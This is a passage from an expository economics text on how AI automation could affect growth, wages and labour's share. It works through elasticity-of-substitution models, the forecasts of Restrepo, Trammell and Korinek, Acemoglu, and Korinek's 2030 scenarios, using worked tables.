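A published reply objected to both numbers. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the ones best suited to being done online, so we can learn little from them about other tasks. Government support also kept output up during that period. The pessimistic value came from a rough guess about how consumers in developing countries substitute between food and other goods. Estimates of how easily industries substitute between one another's products are often much lower.

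The reply's main argument, however, is that a σ of 10 today would not be enough even if it were correct. In a hypothetical economy with only accountants and bricklayers, accountancy starts at 34 percent of output and uses 75 percent remote work, while bricklaying uses 25 percent. Neither trade can substitute between remote and on-site work, but customers switch between the two trades very readily, with an elasticity of 44. Oberfield and Raval's formula also applies here, with trades in place of factories. χ is 0.23, so the σ between remote and on-site work is 0.23 × 44, or about 10.

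If remote work becomes almost free, customers switch to accountancy, but a quarter of the work there still has to happen on site. On-site work makes up 58 percent of all work at the start. If all of it goes into accountancy, it supports 0.58/0.25 = 2.3 times the original output, and no amount of remote work can add more. By then, both trades spend nearly all their money on on-site workers, so the difference between them has disappeared. χ has fallen towards zero, and σ has dropped from 10 to almost zero.

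The ceiling on output depends on the numbers assumed. If accountancy needed only 1 percent on-site work, bricklaying needed 99 percent, and customers switched with an elasticity of 10, today's σ would again be close to 10, but output could grow about fiftyfold. Baqaee and Farhi derive general formulas for how an economy's σ emerges from many producers who supply one another, and how it shifts as their mix of inputs changes. Researchers cannot tell from data on small changes in remote work whether an economy would stall at 2.3 times its present output or reach 50 or 300 times. They would need to know how much on-site work remains in the most remote activities, and whether machines could eventually do that work too.

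## Growth and wages when machines can replace labour

Most estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1, but AI might raise it above 1. The economy could then, in principle, keep growing by adding machines, without any improvement in technology.

### Growth from accumulation alone

Dividing the CES function by K, with A and B set to 1, gives output per unit of capital:

Y/K = [a + (1 − a)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

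When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the term containing L/K shrinks towards zero as capital accumulates. Output per unit of capital and the marginal product of capital, a × (Y/K)^(1−ρ), then both fall towards a floor of a^(1/ρ). With σ = 2 and a = 0.5, the floor is 0.5², or 0.25, so an extra unit of capital adds at least a quarter of a unit of output a year, however much capital the economy already has.

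Capital grows at the rate s × (Y/K) − δ, so it outgrows the workforce for ever if

s × a^(1/ρ) > δ + n.

Solow's example had σ = 2. Pitchford's 1960 paper, included in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky, 2004), extends the condition to every σ above 1. The table continues the CES example with one unit of labour, a saving rate of 24.5 percent and 5 percent depreciation.

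| Capital | Output | Output per unit of capital | Growth of capital | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 19.5% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.43 | 5.6% | 1.04 | 24% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 2.4% | 2.75 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 0.26 | 1.2% | 25.25 | 1% |

Growth slows towards 1.1 percent a year but never falls below it. Unlike in the usual Solow model, the saving rate permanently affects growth. If people saved 29.4 percent instead, long-run growth would be 2.35 percent.

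The floor of 0.25 depends on the units in the example, so it is little guide to any actual economy. According to de La Grandville's *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, income per person permanently grows faster than labour-augmenting technology when σ is above a certain threshold. But raising σ alone cannot bring the American example to such a threshold when the example is measured from its own steady state. Its saving rate of 24.5 percent multiplied by its output per unit of capital, 1/3.5, is 7 percent, which is just enough to cover depreciation and the 2 percent growth of effective labour. A higher σ does not change this balance, so capital and effective labour keep growing at the same rate.

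For capital to pull ahead at the same saving rate, machines must also become more productive. If σ is infinite, the floor is capital's share times today's output per unit of capital, or 0.4/3.5, so A would have to rise by a factor of more than 1/0.4, or 2.5. If σ is 2, the factor is 1/0.4², or about 6.

### When machines are perfect substitutes

With an infinite σ, and the weights absorbed into A and B, output is

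Y = AK + BL.

A machine now produces A units of output a year without labour, so capital eventually grows at the rate sA − δ, as in the AK model, however few workers there are.

Suppose A is 0.5 and labour starts with 60 percent of income. The workforce and B stay fixed, people save 24.5 percent of their income, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| Years | Output growth, A fixed | Labour's share, A fixed | Output growth, A rising 2% a year | Labour's share, A rising 2% a year |
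|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3% | 60% | 11.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 24% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 20 | 7.8% | 11% | 15.4% | 5% |
| 50 | 7.3% | 1% | 30.3% | under 0.01% |

If technology A is fixed, growth settles at 7.25 percent, but if A improves at a steady pace, growth accelerates without limit. Lower saving cannot stop that acceleration as long as the utility curvature η is bounded. Labour's share goes to zero in both cases. Full automation therefore breaks both of the regularities that balanced growth describes, which is Trammell and Korinek's central conclusion.

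They find one exception. Growth needs only machines that can build machines, and making consumer goods might still require workers. Suppose capital reproduces itself without labour, while consumer goods come from a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of 0.4 on capital. If capital grows by 10 percent a year, consumption grows by 4 percent, and workers keep 60 percent of the income from consumer goods. But this result requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Labour would hold consumption back if the elasticity were lower, and labour's share would fall if it were higher. As of 2025, work in progress by one of the two economists had found little sign of such a process in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

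### What happens to wages

In the last table the wage stays constant because each worker adds B units of output however many machines there are. Output per person keeps growing, so labour's share of output shrinks towards zero.

Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption, however. In the σ = 2 economy, machines can also produce output without workers, since output is 0.25K when L is zero, yet the wage rises fiftyfold as capital grows from 1 to 10,000. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, an online essay, also notes that full automation in this sense is compatible with high wages and a low labour share. By Hicks's rule, when extra capital raises output per worker by 10 percent a year, the wage grows by 5 percent if σ is 2 and by 1 percent if σ is 10.

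More capital cannot lower the average wage in any two-input economy with constant returns. Adding machines lowers the return on existing ones or leaves it unchanged. Payments to capital and labour must still add up to output, so whatever the owners of existing machines lose goes to workers. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their original level once enough equipment has accumulated for everyone. If their skills differ, natives gain as a group, but those who do the work the newcomers are best at may lose. Their wages recover if they can change occupation, but may not if the better-paid jobs require skills they cannot acquire.

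A technology that improves only some kinds of capital can lower the average wage. Trammell and Korinek show this with an economy in which capital has two uses. It can become robots, which each produce A units of output alone, or equipment, E, which workers use:

Y = A(K − E) + E^α × (BL)^(1−α).

Owners turn equipment into robots until both earn the same return. The marginal product of equipment, α(BL/E)^(1−α), must then equal A, which gives

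E/BL = (α/A)^(1/(1−α)).

(The paper prints the fraction upside down, but its conclusion is right.) The better the robots, the less equipment each worker has. The wage is (1 − α) × B × (E/BL)^α, and substituting for E/BL gives

growth of the wage = growth of B − α/(1 − α) × growth of A.

In the American example, α is 0.4 and capital earns 11.5 percent before depreciation, so nobody builds robots until A reaches 0.115. If A then doubled, equipment per worker would fall by 68 percent and the wage by 37 percent, although total output would rise. B must grow at least two thirds as fast as A to keep the wage from falling. Workers lose here because robots offer investors a better return than lorries and workshops do, not because robots take their jobs.

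### Robots that wait for wages to rise

Forecasts of full automation usually rest on machines getting better or cheaper. Hanson pointed out a different route in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a growth model in which machines first complement workers and later replace them. Wages initially rise with the productivity of computers, and can eventually fall as fast as computer prices do. Trammell and Korinek use a simple model, inspired partly by Hanson's, to show that rising wages can bring on the change by themselves:

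Y = M × E^α × (L + θR)^(1−α).

Capital consists of equipment E and robots R, and one unit of capital in the form of robots does the work of θ people. It is worth building when θ times the wage exceeds the rent on equipment. The wage is (1 − α)Y/L and the rent before any robots exist is αY/K, so robots start to pay when

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α).

On a balanced growth path, capital per worker keeps rising, so the economy eventually crosses this line even if θ never changes.

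With US figures, a robot that can replace one worker pays for itself once it costs less than 1/0.115, or 8.7, years' wages. Suppose the cheapest robot able to do everything a worker does costs 50 years' wages. If its price stays the same and wages grow by 1.67 percent a year, it becomes worth buying after about 105 years. If its price also falls by 5 percent a year, it takes 26 years. If TFP grew by only 0.11 percent a year, the long-run rate that follows from ideas becoming scarcer, a robot at a constant price would take more than nine centuries to become worth buying.

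Once firms build robots, extra capital stops raising the wage, which then grows at the rate

growth of M − α × growth of θ.

If M grows by 1 percent a year and robots do not improve, wage growth drops from 1.67 to 1 percent. If the work that robots do per unit of cost grows by more than 2.5 percent a year, wages fall.

Trammell and Korinek infer that fast growth and a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point, regardless of current data, and that policymakers would find it hard to steer technology away from this outcome permanently. The inference is sound if growth continues and such a robot is possible at some finite price, but it does not establish when this would happen, as the range from 26 years to nine centuries shows.

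### Land, energy and materials

Machines can build machines, but they cannot build land. Suppose land earns 5 percent of income and combines with everything else in a Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = M × F(K, L)^0.95 × land^0.05.

Once machines can do all the work, F grows as fast as capital, and in the long run capital grows as fast as output. With a fixed amount of land,

growth of Y = growth of M + 0.95 × growth of Y,

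so output grows 20 times as fast as M. If M grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent, compared with 1.67 percent in the American economy without automation. Land turns an accelerating path into a steady one, but the steady rate is enormous.

The economy would take a very long time to reach it. If machines start out producing half their own value each year, and people save 24.5 percent of their income, growth begins at about 8 percent and rises to 11.5 percent after 50 years and 14.5 percent after a century.

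The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls models with Y = AK a knife edge, because growth from accumulation eventually stops if capital's exponent is even slightly below 1. That is correct, but the stopping point can be far away. With an exponent of 0.95 and no technical progress, the capital stock in this example would grow about 60-million-fold before growth stopped.

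Wages grow more slowly than output. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, a worker earns the same as a fixed number of machines. In the long run, the return on a machine settles at the rate savers require. That rate is constant, so the wage is constant too, even though M keeps making both machines and workers more productive. If technology instead improves only machines, by 1 percent a year, output grows by 19 percent and the wage falls by 1 percent a year.

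Imperfect substitution also helps workers here, within limits. Trammell and Korinek find that when technology improves only capital, wages rise only if ρ is smaller than the combined share of capital and labour. If land's share is 5 percent, ρ must be below 0.95, which means σ must be below 20. If land's share were 30 percent, wages would fall with any σ above 3.3.

The growth result is equally sensitive to land's share. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5 percent and see no clear upward trend. Using Casey and Horii's figure of about 9 percent for American land and energy would cut the multiple from 20 to 11.

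Growth also depends on whether natural resources' share of income stays constant. In a CES function with σ = 0.5 between natural resources and everything else, suppose resources start at 5 percent of income and their supply does not change. If all other inputs grow tenfold, output rises 6.9-fold and resource owners receive 34 percent of income. If the other inputs grow a hundredfold, output rises less than 17-fold and resource owners receive 84 percent. No quantity of machines could raise output more than 20-fold unless people found more resources or learned to use them more efficiently. In that economy, income would shift from workers to machine owners, and then to landowners and energy producers.

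Trammell and Korinek do not expect a hard limit of this kind soon. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so enough energy would make them available. Studies also tend to find that other inputs replace energy more easily over long periods than over short ones. But if energy use grew as fast as output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 430 years at 2 percent annual growth, and after only 47 years at 20 percent. Resource constraints are therefore a strong argument against rapid growth continuing for many decades on Earth, though they give little reason to rule out a burst of it.

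### Work valued by the computing power it saves

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* also doubts that labour's share would collapse, because all output becomes somebody's income and people with higher incomes hire other people. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn $17.47 an hour, far above the average wage in India, because their customers are rich. The example shows that people pay for human service they could do without. But higher total income does not guarantee that labour keeps its share, since machine owners can spend their income on things other machines make.

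Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how much income people could still earn from work. He assumes that computers, with robots where necessary, can do every kind of work using a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, which he tentatively suggests includes hospitality, the arts and academic economics.

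Restrepo proves that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even the work in which people have a comparative advantage. If only people did that work, their fixed number would hold back the economy as other bottlenecks expanded, and moving some compute to the work would raise output.

In a simple example, output is the square root of the product of the quantities of task 1 and task 2, and each of 100 workers can do one unit of either task. A computer needs one unit of compute to do a unit of task 1 and four to do a unit of task 2.

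| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour's share | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | Workers do both tasks |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | Computers do task 1, workers task 2 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% | The same, but computers are about to enter task 2 |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% | Computers do task 1 and most of task 2 |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% | Computers do task 1 and nearly all of task 2 |

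Between 100 and 400 units of compute, the wage rises because compute is plentiful and only workers do task 2. Beyond 400, each worker in task 2 frees four units of compute, which can produce one unit of output elsewhere, so the wage stays at one unit of output. Total output is then 0.25 × compute + 100. Compute and labour are now perfect substitutes, even though the two tasks still complement each other.

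Workers in supplementary jobs do no better in the long run. If their wages rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace them, firms would automate their work too. Restrepo thinks many such jobs may stay human because compute is more valuable elsewhere. People could go on working as waiters or musicians, but their wages would stop growing, and the economy's output would barely fall if they stopped working.

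The path to this state depends on what limits automation. In the table, the limit is a shortage of compute, and the wage never falls. Suppose instead that the economy already has 4,000 units of compute, but nobody knows how to automate task 2. Output is then 632, and the wage is high, at 3.16, because workers are scarce relative to computers. When someone finds a method, output jumps to 1,100 and the wage drops to 1.

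### Are workers better off?

Restrepo also proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before automation. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In the example, the wage ends at 1, twice its starting value of 0.5.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, consider the gain to workers much less certain. Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, whereas people today already live with partial automation. In the case where task 2 is suddenly automated, for example, the wage falls to 1, which is above the original 0.5 but far below the 3.16 that workers earned the day before.

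The proof also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the automated economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but he expects AI to expand the supply of such inputs, and notes that the total of wages and land rents would still not fall. Wages alone could fall, however, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

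Thompson and colleagues add that some services, such as professional sport, lose their point without human beings. They do not think this would stop growth, because an economy can grow without limit once computers can do a sufficient subset of tasks. Restrepo's cap on wages might then not apply to athletes, since no amount of compute could replace them. Their earnings would depend on the share of income people wanted to spend on watching them.

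### How fast would compute grow?

Restrepo agrees with Trammell and Korinek that labour's share goes to zero, but they differ more over growth. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and in his model output eventually grows at the same rate. Growth is faster when computers also do the research, but it does not explode, because of his assumption about compute. If the economy could turn its own output into more compute, and each unit became more productive, growth would accelerate as it does in Trammell and Korinek's model.

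His figures also give a rough idea of how far away the end state is. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has been doing, it would match the capacity of those brains in 14 to 19 years.

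Thompson and colleagues doubt that such a pace can last. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent between 2015 and 2018, and without better chips or algorithms, each increase in computing power costs proportionally more. Some tasks may also need vast amounts of computing power. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI score in August 2025 was 16 percent, against 62 percent for the average person. AI scores on the test have since risen far above 16 percent, which weakens the example. Their more durable argument is that firms keep employing people while automation is feasible but more expensive. They cite an estimate that human labour would remain cheaper for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

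If compute becomes abundant, its owners receive almost all income. Restrepo suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource, like land. Taxes on wages would raise too little revenue. If labour's share is 1 percent, as in the last row of the table, a 30 percent tax on wages would raise 0.3 percent of output. Thompson and colleagues warn that wealth inequality could give the shareholders of AI firms overwhelming political power. Workers might then no longer earn their marginal products, and people might need transfers to maintain their welfare.

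## From savings on tasks to GDP: how the concepts are used to forecast

Restrepo's end state may be decades away. Economists who forecast the next few years ask the narrower question of how much output rises when AI makes some tasks cheaper and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, to a first approximation, a cost saving on one activity raises TFP by the saving times the activity's share of spending. If bookkeeping takes 2 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The people and computers that firms no longer need for bookkeeping can produce something else worth 0.2 percent of output. Firms will also buy more bookkeeping at the lower price, but this adds almost nothing when the saving is small, because the last pound they spent on bookkeeping was worth no more than the last pound spent elsewhere.

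The theorem assumes constant returns and an efficient economy. Applying it doesn't require a value for σ, which is useful because economists disagree widely about σ.

σ matters again when savings are large, because they change the shares of spending. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out in 2019 how much this adds to or subtracts from the effect on output. The table shows how a change in the cost of an activity that starts at 10 percent of spending affects output in a CES economy.

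| σ | Cost falls by 10% | Cost falls by 90% | Cost rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.0% | +15% | −32% |
| 1 | +1.1% | +26% | −21% |
| 2 | +1.1% | +90% | −9% |

The small saving is worth about 1 percent whatever σ is, as the theorem implies. With the large saving and σ = 0.5, the activity's share of spending shrinks from 10 to 3 percent as it gets cheaper, so the later savings count for less. With σ = 2, its share grows to 53 percent. So if tasks are complements, a forecast based on today's spending overstates the gain from very large savings and understates the damage when something essential, such as electricity, becomes scarce.

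### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, took the formula from an earlier draft of that paper and put in their own numbers. The TFP gain over ten years is the product of four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
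|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all point the same way and they multiply. (The last input hardly differs at all. Aghion and Bunel believed they were using Acemoglu's own figure.)

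The 20 percent comes from a study that rated which tasks language models could speed up. The 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities each job needs, and Aghion and Bunel assume that a share of tasks equals the same share of GDP. To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain for customer-service staff and a 40 percent gain for analysts. Aghion and Bunel add a study of programmers, who gained 56 percent, and use 25 percent for customer-service staff, the gain they reached after a few months.

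The second input looks like the weakest part of the lower forecast. A study of computer vision found that American firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks at the costs of the time. Using that number for the whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the share rises to about 50 percent in ten years. If costs halve every year, it rises to 80 percent. Across the values they consider plausible, AI adds between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with a central estimate of 0.68.

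They check this against two earlier technology booms. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom around 2000. They expect AI's boost to growth to be temporary, as those were, and to end once every firm has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, an effect the formula leaves out.

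Other forecasts fall in the same range. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year for 65 American industries. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a peak gain of only 0.2 points, in 2032, with TFP and GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035.

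### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues choose inputs for each scenario and solve a task model exactly, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, a value based originally on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations.

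The model also applies this σ to two instances of the same task, such as one contract review done by AI and another done by a lawyer. This is reasonable if every contract needs its own review, but less so if clients can buy more of the cheaper kind of review.

| Inputs | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
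| How often firms use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

| Results for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
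| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Capital stock, relative to no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Hulten's theorem gives the productivity gain in the substantial scenario almost exactly. Labour accounts for 60 percent of spending. AI affects 30 percent of workers' tasks, firms use it 40 percent of the time, and it lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or 36 percent. TFP therefore rises by

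0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. The exact answer is 0.029, slightly lower because the tasks are complements.

GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms also install more capital. Comparing a forecast of TFP with a forecast of GDP can therefore exaggerate how much they disagree. In the modest scenario, TFP rises 0.7 percent in six years, about as much as Acemoglu expected in ten.

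Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. The median result for GDP in 2030 was 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The answers varied widely. About 30 percent of people expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time those tasks take.

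### Why slow investment holds wages down

As in growth accounting, a TFP gain has to show up in the wage or in the rental rate of capital:

0.6 × growth of the wage + 0.4 × growth of the rental rate = TFP gain.

In the long run, once firms have built all the machines they want, the rental rate is unchanged, so workers get the whole gain. In the worked case, the wage rises by 0.032/0.6 = 0.054 in logarithms, or 5.5 percent.

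By 2030 they will not have had time. Automated tasks need machines, and while machines are scarce their owners can charge more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate. The rental rate then ends up 4.6 percent higher, which uses up 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 of the gain. Only 0.014 is left for labour, enough for a wage rise of about 2.4 percent. The exact solution is 1.9 percent, partly because capital's share of income has grown by then. (The 2.1 percent in the table comes from the version of the model with unemployment.)

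Wages depend heavily on how much the capital stock is assumed to grow when the rental rate rises. If it grew by only 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate, the average wage in 2030 would be 1.6 percent lower than without AI in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent lower in the extreme one. If unlimited capital were available at the old rental rate, the average wage would be 5.6 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 30.1 percent higher in the extreme one.

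Workers do worst when AI takes over many tasks but does them only slightly more cheaply. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. The whole wage bill for a task moves to capital even when the saving is small, and a small saving adds little output that could be used to compensate workers. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but it would take 84 percent of that gain to keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI.

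The extreme scenario also requires enormous investment. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, puts GDP in that scenario at $44.4 trillion, which implies about $33.5 trillion without AI. Capital is worth 3.5 years of output, so increasing it by 56 percent would cost about $66 trillion, nearly all of it spent in three and a half years. For comparison, the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025. Korinek and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it worldwide, but they concede that the investment exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would supply.

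The model also has no Euler equation, which would link the return on capital to consumption growth. With the earlier values of η = 2 and θ = 3.2 percent, savers would want a return of about 33 percent if their consumption grew by 15 percent a year, but capital returns 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say that adding this link could raise the return substantially. A higher return would mean less capital, lower GDP and lower wages, so 15 percent growth by 2030 is probably harder to reach than in the scenario, even with the same AI.

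### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues call their framework "a stark simplification of a complex reality". Among other things, it omits "catastrophic risks, political economy considerations, business cycles, and possible financial market disruptions". It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. In the model, unemployment doesn't reduce other businesses' sales, so a wave of layoffs cannot cause a recession.

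AI's effect on research adds very little to the GDP forecast. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent higher than without AI, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take decades to accumulate. The forecast accounts for faster progress in AI itself only through the assumed gain per task. Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate of the research effect as a lower bound.

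Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, and Anthropic lists the criticisms it has not yet dealt with. More than one reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some doubted that the occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. Several wanted a clearer statement that the model omits the boost to demand from building data centres.

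### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Ben Moll was one of those reviewers. Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, and they show that an undergraduate growth model can turn this into double-digit growth once machines replace labour and diminishing returns disappear. They doubt that it will happen in the next 10 to 15 years, because such models need five assumptions to hold together:

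1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever becomes automated, rather than on messy jobs, human relationships or scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second assumption fails if σ is low, as in the weak-links model. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) questions the third. It argues that automation on this scale would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market, which could deprive AI developers of the returns that fund further innovation.

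Moll and Imas suggest guessing how rich people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are now. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it would then have to be 6.1 percent a year for output to double by year 15.

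If each of the five conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the probability that all five hold would be only 17 percent. But they are not independent, since AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, and not every model needs all five. In the earlier example with perfect substitutes and fixed technology, growth started at 10.3 percent without any research. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent without robots, although its assumed gains per task would probably require AI that improves itself. The list is a more convincing argument against decades of double-digit growth than against a single year of it.

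Moll has bet on his view with the philosopher William MacAskill. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays $40,000 if American GDP per person grows by 15 percent or more in any one-year period by the end of 2033, and MacAskill pays him $10,000 if it does not. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes a rebound from a recession. Two similar bets bring the total stakes to $240,000 against $60,000. At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

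### The case for faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none is decisive. They argue that a workforce of AI systems can expand quickly, which gives output increasing returns because the workforce grows along with capital and technology. In their view, AI that can broadly replace human labour could plausibly raise growth about tenfold.

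Very fast growth may not require full automation. In the model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. The model's default ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, so this result does not come from assuming that tasks are easy to substitute for one another.

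It is also fairly close to the extreme scenario, in which AI performs 30 percent of workers' tasks (0.5 × 0.6) and growth reaches 15 percent. The two models use somewhat different methods of counting tasks, but their results for that much automation are broadly similar. They differ more over when it will happen, the first item on Moll and Imas's list.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups still disagree widely even when they are paid to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about how the world changes.

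### What the data show so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds AI's effects mainly in investment and prices. Spending on data centres has surged, and the prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to raise overall inflation. Effects on employment look small and mixed, though there is some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers.

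The effect on productivity also looks small. According to EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity*, output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. It has grown faster since, but Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to causes that predate generative AI.

Under all three scenarios, we would expect no visible effect in the national statistics. With the mid-2026 inputs, the formula gives a total TFP gain of between 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 and 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45, or 0.25 to 0.4 percent, spread over several years. That is too small to detect in those statistics, so the lack of a visible effect is not evidence for the modest scenario.

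Surveys of firms give similar results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that American firms' use of AI is widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive. Executives attributed the gains more to innovation and higher demand than to lower costs. The savings in Acemoglu's formula come from studies of how productively people do existing tasks, so they would omit much of the gain from innovation and higher demand.

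### Telling the scenarios apart

One question in a Federal Reserve monitoring guide (2026) is whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or start to appear in the labour market and aggregate productivity. Investment figures alone cannot answer it, because GDP includes a data centre when firms build it, even if it never makes anyone more productive.

The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, but the use of AI should separate them before GDP does. The adoption curves that Korinek and colleagues assume imply roughly the following for the start of 2028:

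| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI performs | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Points added to annual TFP growth since mid-2026 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Only the last of these productivity effects would stand out from ordinary fluctuations. To distinguish the modest scenario from the substantial one, economists would need good surveys of how often people use AI for a given task, how much time it saves, and whether a person still does part of the work. The current figure for how often firms use AI is a rough judgement, because surveys mostly measure whether firms use AI at all, not how often.

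Relative wages would be a useful second sign. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, pay for electricians and care workers rises relative to pay for office staff. Unemployment among people who used to do cognitive work also rises, reaching 4.5 percent by 2030 in the substantial scenario and 17.9 percent in the extreme one. A falling labour share is harder to interpret, because the labour share was already falling before AI. It would point more clearly to automation if, in industries where firms had handed many tasks to AI, the return on capital rose at the same time and markups had not changed.
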